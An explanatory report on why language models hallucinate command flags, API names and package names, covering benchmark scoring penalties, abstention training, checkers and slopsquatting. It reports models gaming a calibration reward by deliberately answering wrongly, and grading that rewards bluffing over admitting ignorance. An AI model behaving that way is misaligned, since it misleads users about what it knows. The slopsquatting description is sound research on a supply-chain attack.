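Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty k has to be t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with a 0.6 probability of being correct then earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. One with a probability of 0.9 earns 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, so the model should answer.

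Kalai and colleagues recommend this rule for testing language models. They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that answer questions from retrieved documents, used a penalty of 4, which puts the threshold at 0.8.

For flags, the points can represent minutes of the user's time. Suppose a correct flag saves the user five minutes with the manual, and a wrong one immediately produces an error message and wastes one minute. The penalty is then 1/5, or 0.2, and the threshold is about 0.17, so even a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right is worth making.

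A silent failure can take far more time to fix. Someone who follows an old text about tar and writes `--exclude=skip.txt` will pack all the files listed in `skip.txt` instead of leaving them out. If one of those files contains passwords that take eight hours to change, the penalty is 480/5 = 96 and the threshold is 0.99.

Rare mistakes that go unnoticed can account for most of the average loss, even when most mistakes are visible. If one wrong answer in twenty wastes eight hours and the others waste a minute each, the average loss is about 25 minutes, which makes the penalty 5 and the threshold 0.83. An invented tar option does little harm because tar rejects it. An invented package name may do much more, because an attacker may have registered it, and then the installation succeeds.

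The rule works only if p is accurate. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time when its confidence score is 0.9. With a penalty of 3, it would answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer instead of gaining 0.6.

### Why benchmarks encourage guessing

Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They argue that hallucinations survive the training that follows pretraining because developers tune their models to do well on such tests.

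In a hypothetical example, two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The second model therefore has 64 correct answers instead of 60, but also 36 wrong ones.

| Penalty | Threshold | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 60 | 28 |
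| 3 | 0.75 | 60 | −44 |

Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still lead the grader to score an admission of ignorance below a fair response that contains hallucinations. Four of the ten use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept wrong answers, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

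One of the nine, SWE-bench, is closely related to the problem of invented names. It gives a model real software to repair and checks whether the repair passes a set of tests. A model that can't remember a function's name gets no credit for reporting this, but it might pass by guessing.

OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. According to IBM Think, o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than a smaller GPT-5 model, but it also guessed much more often and was wrong 75 per cent of the time.

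Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for each question. Some school and university entrance exams have done this, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Without a stated threshold, the right level of caution is unclear, and no single model can be best at every level. The researchers also want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt the change, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if those benchmarks still favour guessing.

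A stated confidence threshold also lets an examiner test what "Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls behavioural calibration. The examiner raises the threshold from, say, 0.5 to 0.9 and checks whether the model withholds the answers it is less sure of. The model never has to state its confidence as a number, and the examiner only has to compare its accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

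### Objections to the benchmark argument

The case for blaming benchmarks rests on a proof about incentives and a survey of grading rules. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under different scoring rules to see which version guessed more. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that changing a benchmark's scoring affects which models developers release, but affects training only if they also train on that benchmark.

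The same paper discusses a result by Yin in which training on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, led to hallucinations about tools. The training rewarded correct numbers but never rewarded declining, and the habit of always answering apparently spread to tasks where the model should have declined. If this interpretation is correct, training on exercises that contain no command-line flags could still teach a model to invent them.

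The incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where even a random choice is sometimes right. Although a random string would almost never be a valid flag, a model's guesses are far from random. If an unfamiliar program has a trial mode, `--dry-run` has a reasonable chance of being the correct flag for it.

Kate Soule, who manages technical products for IBM's Granite models, said on a podcast that better benchmarks would not end hallucinations. Soule expects developers to need other tools too, including ones that check whether evidence supports a statement. Kalai and colleagues also accept that a search tool doesn't remove a model's incentive to guess, because a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

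Another possible remedy is to change pretraining so that it penalizes "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told IBM Think that this might make models worse overall, since researchers don't fully understand why ordinary pretraining works so well.

For some programming tasks, a penalty of zero for wrong answers can be reasonable. An agent that can run its own commands loses only a few seconds when tar rejects an option, and it can then try another. But the same model also answers people who can't test the command immediately, and a habit of guessing may harm them.

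### How current models score

One prominent test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), does penalize wrong answers. Researchers at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asked 36 models 6,000 short questions on 42 topics. One programming question asks which type of error JavaScript throws when a program applies `delete` to `super.prop`. The models had no tools, and the instructions told them that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer.

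Another model sorted the responses into c correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. The two main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The net score subtracts one point for each error, so its threshold is 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right. So a model with 90 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 80 per cent, although only 8 per cent of its responses were wrong.

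The rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model answers 60 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20, its rate is 50 per cent. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it abstained on, the rate rises to 67 per cent, even though it makes the same number of errors. The rate is useful for judging what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, but misleading as an estimate of how often it is wrong.

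In November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the most questions correctly, at 39 per cent each, but had hallucination rates of 64 and 81 per cent.

Scores rose quickly after that. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2 per cent of the questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 72.6 per cent, giving a net score of about 43. The previous version, Claude Fable 5, had the same net score, with 65.4 per cent correct and a hallucination rate of 63.6 per cent. For every 100 questions, the newer model gave about 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong ones. These cancel out when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, but a penalty of 3 would give the newer model a lower net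 score.

The company then replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Around the beginning of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with a net score of 54, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46. Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, followed by Carbon at 11 per cent.

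From these figures and the two formulas, one can estimate how Carbon and Fable 5.1 would compare under other penalties.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (per cent) | about 59 | 68 |
| Wrong (per cent) | about 5 | about 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 0 | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

The two models would tie at a penalty of about 0.54, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.35. If the results carried over to command-line flags, Fable 5.1 would be better for someone who sees every error immediately, and Carbon would be much better for someone writing a script that can fail silently. That is a large assumption, because the figures cover law, medicine and business as well as software.

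Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4 per cent also involves a trade-off. Its net score was not among the top three, so it can have answered at most about half of the questions correctly. It must have abstained or given a partial answer on nearly all the others.

Artificial Analysis includes these results in the overall index it uses to rank models. Correct answers count for 10 per cent of the index and avoiding hallucinations for 5 per cent. This is the kind of change to a prominent leaderboard that Kalai and colleagues called for, although most of the index still comes from tests of whether a model completes a task.

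### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions that call for abstention. Some questions had no known answer, and others left out necessary details, relied on false premises or depended on outdated information. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, where developers train reasoning models most directly. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

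*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models could recognize an unsolvable problem, although they did not say so in their answers. Similarly, the push towards abstention in the commit-abstain circuit comes late and is often too weak to make the model abstain.

A request to use tar's `--exclude-dir` has a false premise, because tar has no such flag, so *AbstentionBench* is fairly relevant to invented names that a user supplies. It is less relevant to a request for a tar command that skips a directory, which has an answer that the model may or may not recall. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored, but it might also make a model more likely to answer when recall fails.

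Reasoning can also lead to longer answers. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, which covers Fan and colleagues' study, reports that models that reasoned more wrote more detailed responses, with more claims that could be wrong. For example, a model that adds five optional flags to a tar command could get any of them wrong.

The *AbstentionBench* results date from 2025 and may not describe current models. Gemini 4 Argon had its 4 per cent rate at its high setting, so extensive reasoning evidently doesn't prevent a model from abstaining often. How a developer rewards the reasoning may matter more than the reasoning itself.

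### Training on missing facts

Fine-tuning a model on a tool's manual could teach it names it lacks, but may also make it hallucinate more. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study led by Zorik Gekhman in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

One plausible explanation is that the training examples teach the model new facts and also teach it to give specific answers to questions whose answers it doesn't know. A model that learns this habit will more readily name an option for any tool, including tools the manual never mentions. Zucchet and colleagues found a separate problem in their small model, where new facts displaced old ones. Both results are reasons to put the manual in the prompt, if it fits, instead of training the model on it.

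### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct method. The model answers many questions, a grader assigns a reward to each response, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for an error, the best policy is the threshold rule, and the model can learn to follow it without stating its confidence.

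*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier versions. TruthRL used a penalty of 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5, and Reinforced Hesitation trained a separate model for each of several penalties. Each trained model therefore has a fixed level of caution. This is inconvenient for command-line flags, because the same person may want a quick guess at one time and a reliable backup script at another. The paper's method makes the threshold adjustable after training. It largely preserved the models' general abilities, and their calibration was competitive with that of other methods.

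A different approach rewards a model for describing its confidence accurately. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), a model labels its answer with a word such as "sure" or "unsure", and it gets the reward only if the label matches an estimate of its confidence. Earlier methods often used one estimate of uncertainty for the whole question, which led models to abstain on questions they could answer, or to answer when their confidence was low. The paper's method therefore judges each answer separately.

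Rewarding a model only for accurate confidence can favour deliberately wrong answers. Suppose a model states a confidence q, and the reward is −(q − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that has a 60 per cent chance of being right and states 0.6 earns −0.24 on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0, it earns 0, the highest possible reward. Adding one point for each correct answer fixes this example, because the honest answer then earns 0.36 on average and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

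*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that, under some rewards, small Qwen and Gemma models learned to answer wrongly so that their low confidence would be accurate. They did this mostly by abstaining, which the grading counted as wrong, and abstentions rose as accuracy fell. A reward designed to remove any gain from deliberate errors did not have this effect. The study also reports trade-offs between accuracy and calibration, so a developer can't judge such training by calibration alone.

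Training for abstention may also do little about errors that come from strong associations, as Cheang and colleagues found with Llama. `tar --exclude-dir` may be one of these errors. A reward can teach a model to act on a sign of doubt only when such a sign is present.

People who use a commercial model can't retrain it, but they can describe the payoffs in the prompt. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this approach, which doesn't require access to the model's weights. The user can set the penalty for a wrong answer to suit the task, such as 0.2 for an experiment and 96 for a script that handles passwords. However, a model that abstains more often after reading about a penalty may have become more cautious in general. Showing that it follows the stated threshold requires varying the penalty and checking which answers it withholds. The title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reflects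 this distinction.

### Abstaining too often

A model can also abstain too often. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model with a 95 per cent chance of naming the right option gives up 0.8 points on average by declining. Soule describes the extreme case of a model that replies "I don't know" to everything, which makes no errors but is useless.

Abstaining loses many more correct answers when most answers are already right. In the earlier example of 1,000 commands, a model that withheld every command with a low confidence score would avoid 24 mistakes but lose 194 correct answers. That would be worthwhile only if a mistake did about eight times as much harm as a correct answer did good, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.89.

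Whether models already abstain too often depends on the task. The models that Dasu and colleagues tested almost never refused a code request that had a real solution, so they could have been much more cautious. The models that Nguyen and colleagues tested often abstained on answerable questions. Making both groups more cautious by the same amount would help the first but probably harm the second.

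Better information can reduce both kinds of error, while changing the threshold only trades one for the other. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small additional network on the activity of the commit-abstain circuit and let it decide whether the model should answer. It made 2.5 times fewer wrongful abstentions than the model alone, and its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate overall. The gains carried over to question sets that the researchers had not used in training, though not to any test involving code.

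An overly cautious model is most likely to withhold flags that are real but rare, because it may doubt them as much as invented ones. But users have the most reason to ask about rare flags, since they already know the common ones or can find them in any tutorial.

### Giving a less specific answer

A model that can't give an exact name can still give a less specific answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The vaguer answer is less useful but much more likely to be true. A similar answer about tar would be "tar can exclude paths; check the option's name".

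A model that is unsure of a full name can still give part of it. In the earlier example of ten repeated requests for a tar command, eight answers gave the same option, and all ten gave one beginning with `--exclude`. If agreement is a fair guide to accuracy, a model with a threshold of 0.9 should give the beginning and withhold the full name. The user could then quickly find the right option by searching the output of `tar --help` for "exclude".

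A model that can give a useful but vaguer answer should need more confidence to give the exact one. Suppose the vaguer answer is certain to be true and saves the user three of the five minutes, so it is worth 0.6 points. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong name, an exact name with probability p of being right earns 4p − 3 points on average. This exceeds 0.6 only when p is above 0.9, whereas the threshold was 0.75 without the vaguer answer. A model whose confidence is 0.8 should therefore give the exact name if its only alternative is "I don't know", but give the vaguer answer if it has one.

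Current tests don't measure this choice well. *AA-Omniscience* has a category for partly correct answers, such as "25" when the question asks for a heating value to one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. But a model that shares such partial knowledge gains nothing in the net score, the same as if it had abstained. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their proposal, which recognizes only correct answers, errors and "I don't know".

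To be safe, an answer has to leave out the part that the model doesn't know. A vaguer answer can do this, but a warning doesn't. If a model writes `tar --exclude-dir=build -cf site.tar site` and adds that the user should verify the option, the invented name is still in the command for the user to copy. Dasu and colleagues saw many responses of this kind.

Abstaining is easy in a conversation but difficult in a program, because a shell script needs the whole option. A line that ends at `--exclude` with nothing after it will not work. A model writing such a script can leave a clearly marked gap for the user to fill, or check the tool's help before writing the line.

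## Checking a name before using it

An assistant that can run `tar --help` doesn't have to remember tar's options. It can copy a name from the list the command prints, but it still has to choose the right one.

Every check of this kind compares a name with an outside record, such as a tool's help text, an installed library or a package registry. If the record has gaps, a real name can look invented. A name in the record can also be wrong for the task, as git's `--work-tree` was in *KaliBench*.

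### Checking shell commands

The checker that Asaad Althoubi describes in *Look Before You Leap* runs three tests before a command takes effect. It uses the Unix shell bash to parse the command without running it, looks for the program on the computer, and compares each flag with a list extracted from the tool's manual page and help text. Subcommands have their own lists, so a flag for `git commit` doesn't count as a flag for git itself. If the checker can't extract any flags for a tool, it allows the command.

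Althoubi tested the checker on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. A fifth were valid commands from tldr, a volunteer-maintained collection of command-line examples. The rest were altered versions, divided equally among four kinds of error: nonexistent programs, syntax errors, invalid long flags and invalid short flags. The checker caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0 per cent of the valid ones. It caught every nonexistent program and syntax error, but only 91.6 per cent of the invalid flags.

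The false alarms all came from real flags missing from the lists. About 30 per cent of these flags had one hyphen and several letters, a form that could be a single flag or several short ones combined, like `-cf` in tar. Ignoring flags of this form cut the false-alarm rate to 7.0 per cent. The checker still caught just as many errors, because none of the invalid flags in the test had this form.

Altered commands may not resemble the mistakes that models make. The only commands written by a model were 42 from a version of Claude, all valid. The test of invalid flags was also partly circular, because Althoubi counted an altered flag as invalid if it was absent from a list taken from the tool's help and manual, and the checker relies on the same kinds of text. The checker should therefore catch almost any such flag when it has a list, and it had one for 91.1 per cent of the tools. But if a manual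 page mentions another program's flag, that flag could wrongly end up on the list, and this test would not reveal the mistake.

In the test, four in five commands were invalid, but most commands in ordinary use are valid. Suppose again that 30 of 1,000 commands contain an invented flag. With the lower false-alarm rate, the checker would catch about 27 of them and raise 68 false alarms. The confidence score in the earlier example caught 24 and raised 194 false alarms. Althoubi recommends warning about a doubtful flag and blocking a command only if it fails the syntax or program test, because neither test produced a false alarm. After a warning, the model can read the help text, which wastes little time if the flag is real.

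### Visible and silent failures

Running a command also checks it, but only if a mistake produces an error. Althoubi distinguishes a clean failure, in which the action doesn't take effect and the agent can recover, from a silent failure, in which the action takes effect wrongly and nothing signals a problem.

A second experiment, with 640 edits to Python files, shows how much this depends on the form of an instruction. Some edits quoted the exact code to replace. If the file had since changed, these edits either still worked or found no match and failed without damaging it. Other edits gave line numbers, and when the file had shifted by a single line, 99.1 per cent of them corrupted it without an error.

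An invented flag usually causes an error. For example, tar stops when given `--exclude-dir`, which is not one of its options. A flag whose meaning has changed, such as tar's `--exclude`, still runs but may not do what the user expects. Invented parameters can also fail silently, because some Python functions accept any named argument and ignore the ones they don't use.

Even a visible failure can do harm if nobody is there to read the message. Suppose a nightly script contains these two lines:

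```
tar --exclude-dir=build -cf site.tar site
rm -r site
```

tar reports an error and creates no archive. By default, however, a shell script continues after a failed command, so the second line deletes the directory. Joining the two commands with `&&` would prevent this, because the shell would then run the second only if the first succeeded.

### Static analysis of library calls

Static analysis examines a program without running it. The Python tools Mypy and Pyright compare each call with a description of the library's functions and the types of data they accept. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested both on code that six models had written for three sets of problems. They also generated a grammar, a set of rules for valid library calls, from the libraries' documentation and tested it.

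Between 8.1 and 40 per cent of the responses used library features that don't exist, by the researchers' broad definition. The tools detected between 14 and 85 per cent of these hallucinations, depending on the model and the problems. The researchers inspected 200 cases from each set by hand to estimate how much better such tools could become. The table gives the results for Mypy and Pyright together, as percentages.

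| Problem set | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 77.0 |
| ODEX | 19.0 | 4.0 | 70.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0 | 10.0 | 48.5 |

The researchers used their own judgement to estimate the most that a better tool could catch, and their highest estimate was 77 per cent. The best detection rate was higher, at 85 per cent, because many of the warnings were right only by luck.

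The upper limit is probably higher for invented names alone. The researchers counted a program as a hallucination if it stopped with one of four kinds of Python error, including type errors, which can occur when every name is real. In ODEX and BigCodeBench, they attributed more than a third of the apparent hallucinations to unclear requests. Mypy and the grammar did best on missing modules and failed imports, where they only had to look up a name.

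Functions and parameters are harder to check because a tool first has to work out which library a call belongs to. For example, the grammar missed an invented parameter, `punctuation_pattern`, in a call to `CountVectorizer`, a class that turns text into word counts. The program had imported the class directly, so the call didn't include the library's name, which the grammar needed to recognize the call.

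### When an invented package exists

A user can check a package name by looking it up on PyPI or npm. The lookup fails if nobody has registered the name. But registration is free, and neither registry reviews a first upload. An attacker can ask models for code, collect the package names they invent, and publish malware under those names. A user who looks up one of those names will then find the attacker's package and be able to install it. This attack is called slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term.

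Checking that a package exists can mislead a user even when no attacker has registered the name. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. PyPI has a package with that name, but it formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`. The release date and description would reveal the mistake, so a user should read the package's page as well as check that the package exists.

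Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 names invented by models were registered within about six months. At least one of the new packages contained malware, which npm removed, but Churilov did not inspect 22 others. Some may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to reserve the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

Churilov's list of names that all five models invent was accidentally public for six months. In that time, one of its 104 names and 24 of the 2,178 other names gained an owner, about 1 per cent of each group. The study was small and could reliably detect only a rise to about 10 per cent, so it does not rule out a modest effect of publication.

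There is good evidence that people and programs install invented packages. Aikido, a security company, describes an experiment in which a researcher named Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name `huggingface-cli`. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba copied the install command into the instructions for one of its projects.

Another name, `react-codeshift`, spread without anyone planting it. It is apparently a blend of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced it to a set of instructions for coding agents that a model wrote in October 2025. By January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name to keep attackers from using it, 237 public code repositories contained it. The empty package then had one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following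 the instructions, because downloads of other unused packages normally stop after the first day.

PhantomRaven, a series of npm packages that secretly collected data from developers' computers, came closer to a real attack. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, identified 88 such packages published between November 2025 and February 2026. They found no sign of stolen passwords or keys, and the packages' author later told them that the packages were security research. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports that the names in an earlier wave exploited model hallucinations. But many of the later names shorten a real one, as `transform-typescript` shortens `@babel/plugin-transform-typescript`, and people make that mistake too. Misal and Raj give no example of a model recommending one of the packages.

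Package registries can block some risky names. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier list of more than 100 invented names, PyPI's rules already blocked all but 41. Invented flags don't carry the same risk, because an outsider can't add `--exclude-dir` to someone else's copy of tar.

### Documentation, error messages and constrained generation

A model can consult an outside source before, during or after writing a name. Reading documentation first gives the model the name's exact form. In Jain and colleagues' tests, this greatly increased the share of valid API calls, although irrelevant pages caused new errors.

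Documentation helps most with details that a model can't work out from the code. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), a weak agent had to add a method that followed a rule the code didn't reveal. It failed all three attempts in each of three projects without a description of the rule, and succeeded every time with one. Descriptions of code that the agent could read made no difference. A model usually can't work out the spelling of an unfamiliar flag unless it has the tool's source code.

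Documentation can also be wrong. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen followed the instructions for MikroORM, a database library, and found that they named an npm package nobody had published. A model could copy that name exactly and still get an error.

Running the command tests the name against the installed version, which may differ from the version the manual describes. But the error message may show only that the name is wrong, so the model has to guess again. Running the install command is a dangerous way to check a package name, because installation can run an attacker's code, as it did with the PhantomRaven packages.

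A repaired program may run and still be wrong. Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave o3-mini, an OpenAI model, faulty programs and descriptions of their errors, and asked it to fix them. For GPT-4's answers to the DS-1000 problems, the share that ran rose from 76.8 to 85.3 per cent, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 47.7 to 49.3 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from programs that no longer crashed but still gave wrong results. The results were better on ODEX, where the share that ran rose from 57.0 to 67.5 per cent and the share that passed rose from 35.2 to 43.2 per cent.

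Constrained generation prevents a model from writing an invalid name. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token that can't lead to a valid name to zero, and the model chooses from the rest. In the earlier tar example, where `=` had a probability of 0.55 and `-dir` had 0.35, removing `-dir` raises the probability of `=` to 0.55/0.65, or about 0.85, if the other tokens are all valid.

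This works less well if the model splits `-dir` into a hyphen and `dir`. The software has to allow the hyphen, because `--exclude-from` and other real options contain it. It then rules out `dir`, so the model has to finish some other option. The model might write `--exclude-tag=build`, which leaves out the contents of any directory that contains a file named `build`. The command would then do the wrong thing without showing an error, whereas the invented option would have failed visibly.

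Miranda-Pena and colleagues tried constrained generation with their grammar on three small models. On ODEX, the share of responses with nonexistent features fell by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. On the other two sets, it fell for some models and rose for others. Qwen3 8B, the most accurate of the three, solved fewer problems in every set with the grammar, and its score on DS-1000 dropped from 34.2 to 29.9 per cent. One reason is that the grammar ruled out some valid code because the documentation was incomplete. A list of flags is much simpler than a grammar for Python, so the method may work better for commands.

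### Whether a model looks

These sources only help if a model consults them. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) studied 557 sessions in which coding agents worked on real projects. API references accounted for only 1.3 per cent of the agents' interactions with documentation. Most of the rest involved instructions written for agents and the agents' own notes. The study covered only files in the project, so it would have missed an agent that opened a website or ran `tar --help`.

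In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues told agents to read a library's documentation and write as little code of their own as possible. The agents still wrote their own versions of features the library already provided. More forceful instructions increased their use of the library, so part of the problem seems to be how agents choose to work.

A model might also skip the lookup because a name seems familiar. This would fit the evidence that some models are less likely to abstain when they recognize a subject, but no study appears to have tested it with documentation. Systems that search only when a token's probability is low, like the one Jain and colleagues tested, similarly miss wrong names that a model writes confidently. A checker that runs on every command avoids this problem, and Althoubi's typically takes less than three milliseconds once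 it has built a tool's list. Under the threshold rule, a model should also look up names it is fairly sure of if a mistake could go unnoticed.

### Changing the tool to fit the guess

Developers can also make an invented name work by adding it to the program. Steve Yegge did this repeatedly with Beads, a program that coding agents use to track their tasks. In his essay *Software Survival 3.0*, quoted by Willison (2026), he describes watching what agents tried to do with Beads and then implementing it. After four months, the program had more than 100 subcommands, many with aliases and alternative forms, and Yegge reports that nearly every guess agents made was correct. He calls this approach "Desire Paths", after the trails people wear into grass where they prefer to walk. The quoted passage gives no error rates from before or after the changes.

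The approach suits a new or obscure tool, because a model trained on little text about it has to rely on naming conventions. It is harder to apply to an established program. If tar's developers added `--exclude-dir`, older copies would still reject it, and models might recommend it to people who have those copies. The new option would also have to do what users expect. In grep, `--exclude-dir` skips only directories, whereas tar's `--exclude=build` also skips an ordinary file named `build`. If the developers made `--exclude-dir` an alias for `--exclude`, a backup could omit that file without warning.

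Developers can also test a library's design on agents before releasing it. Orlanski and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra sketch programs that would use a library, design the library around those programs, and try it out on other agents. This raised the library's score by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, mainly because the agents wrote simpler programs. The score measured whether those programs were correct and simple, and didn't count invented names.
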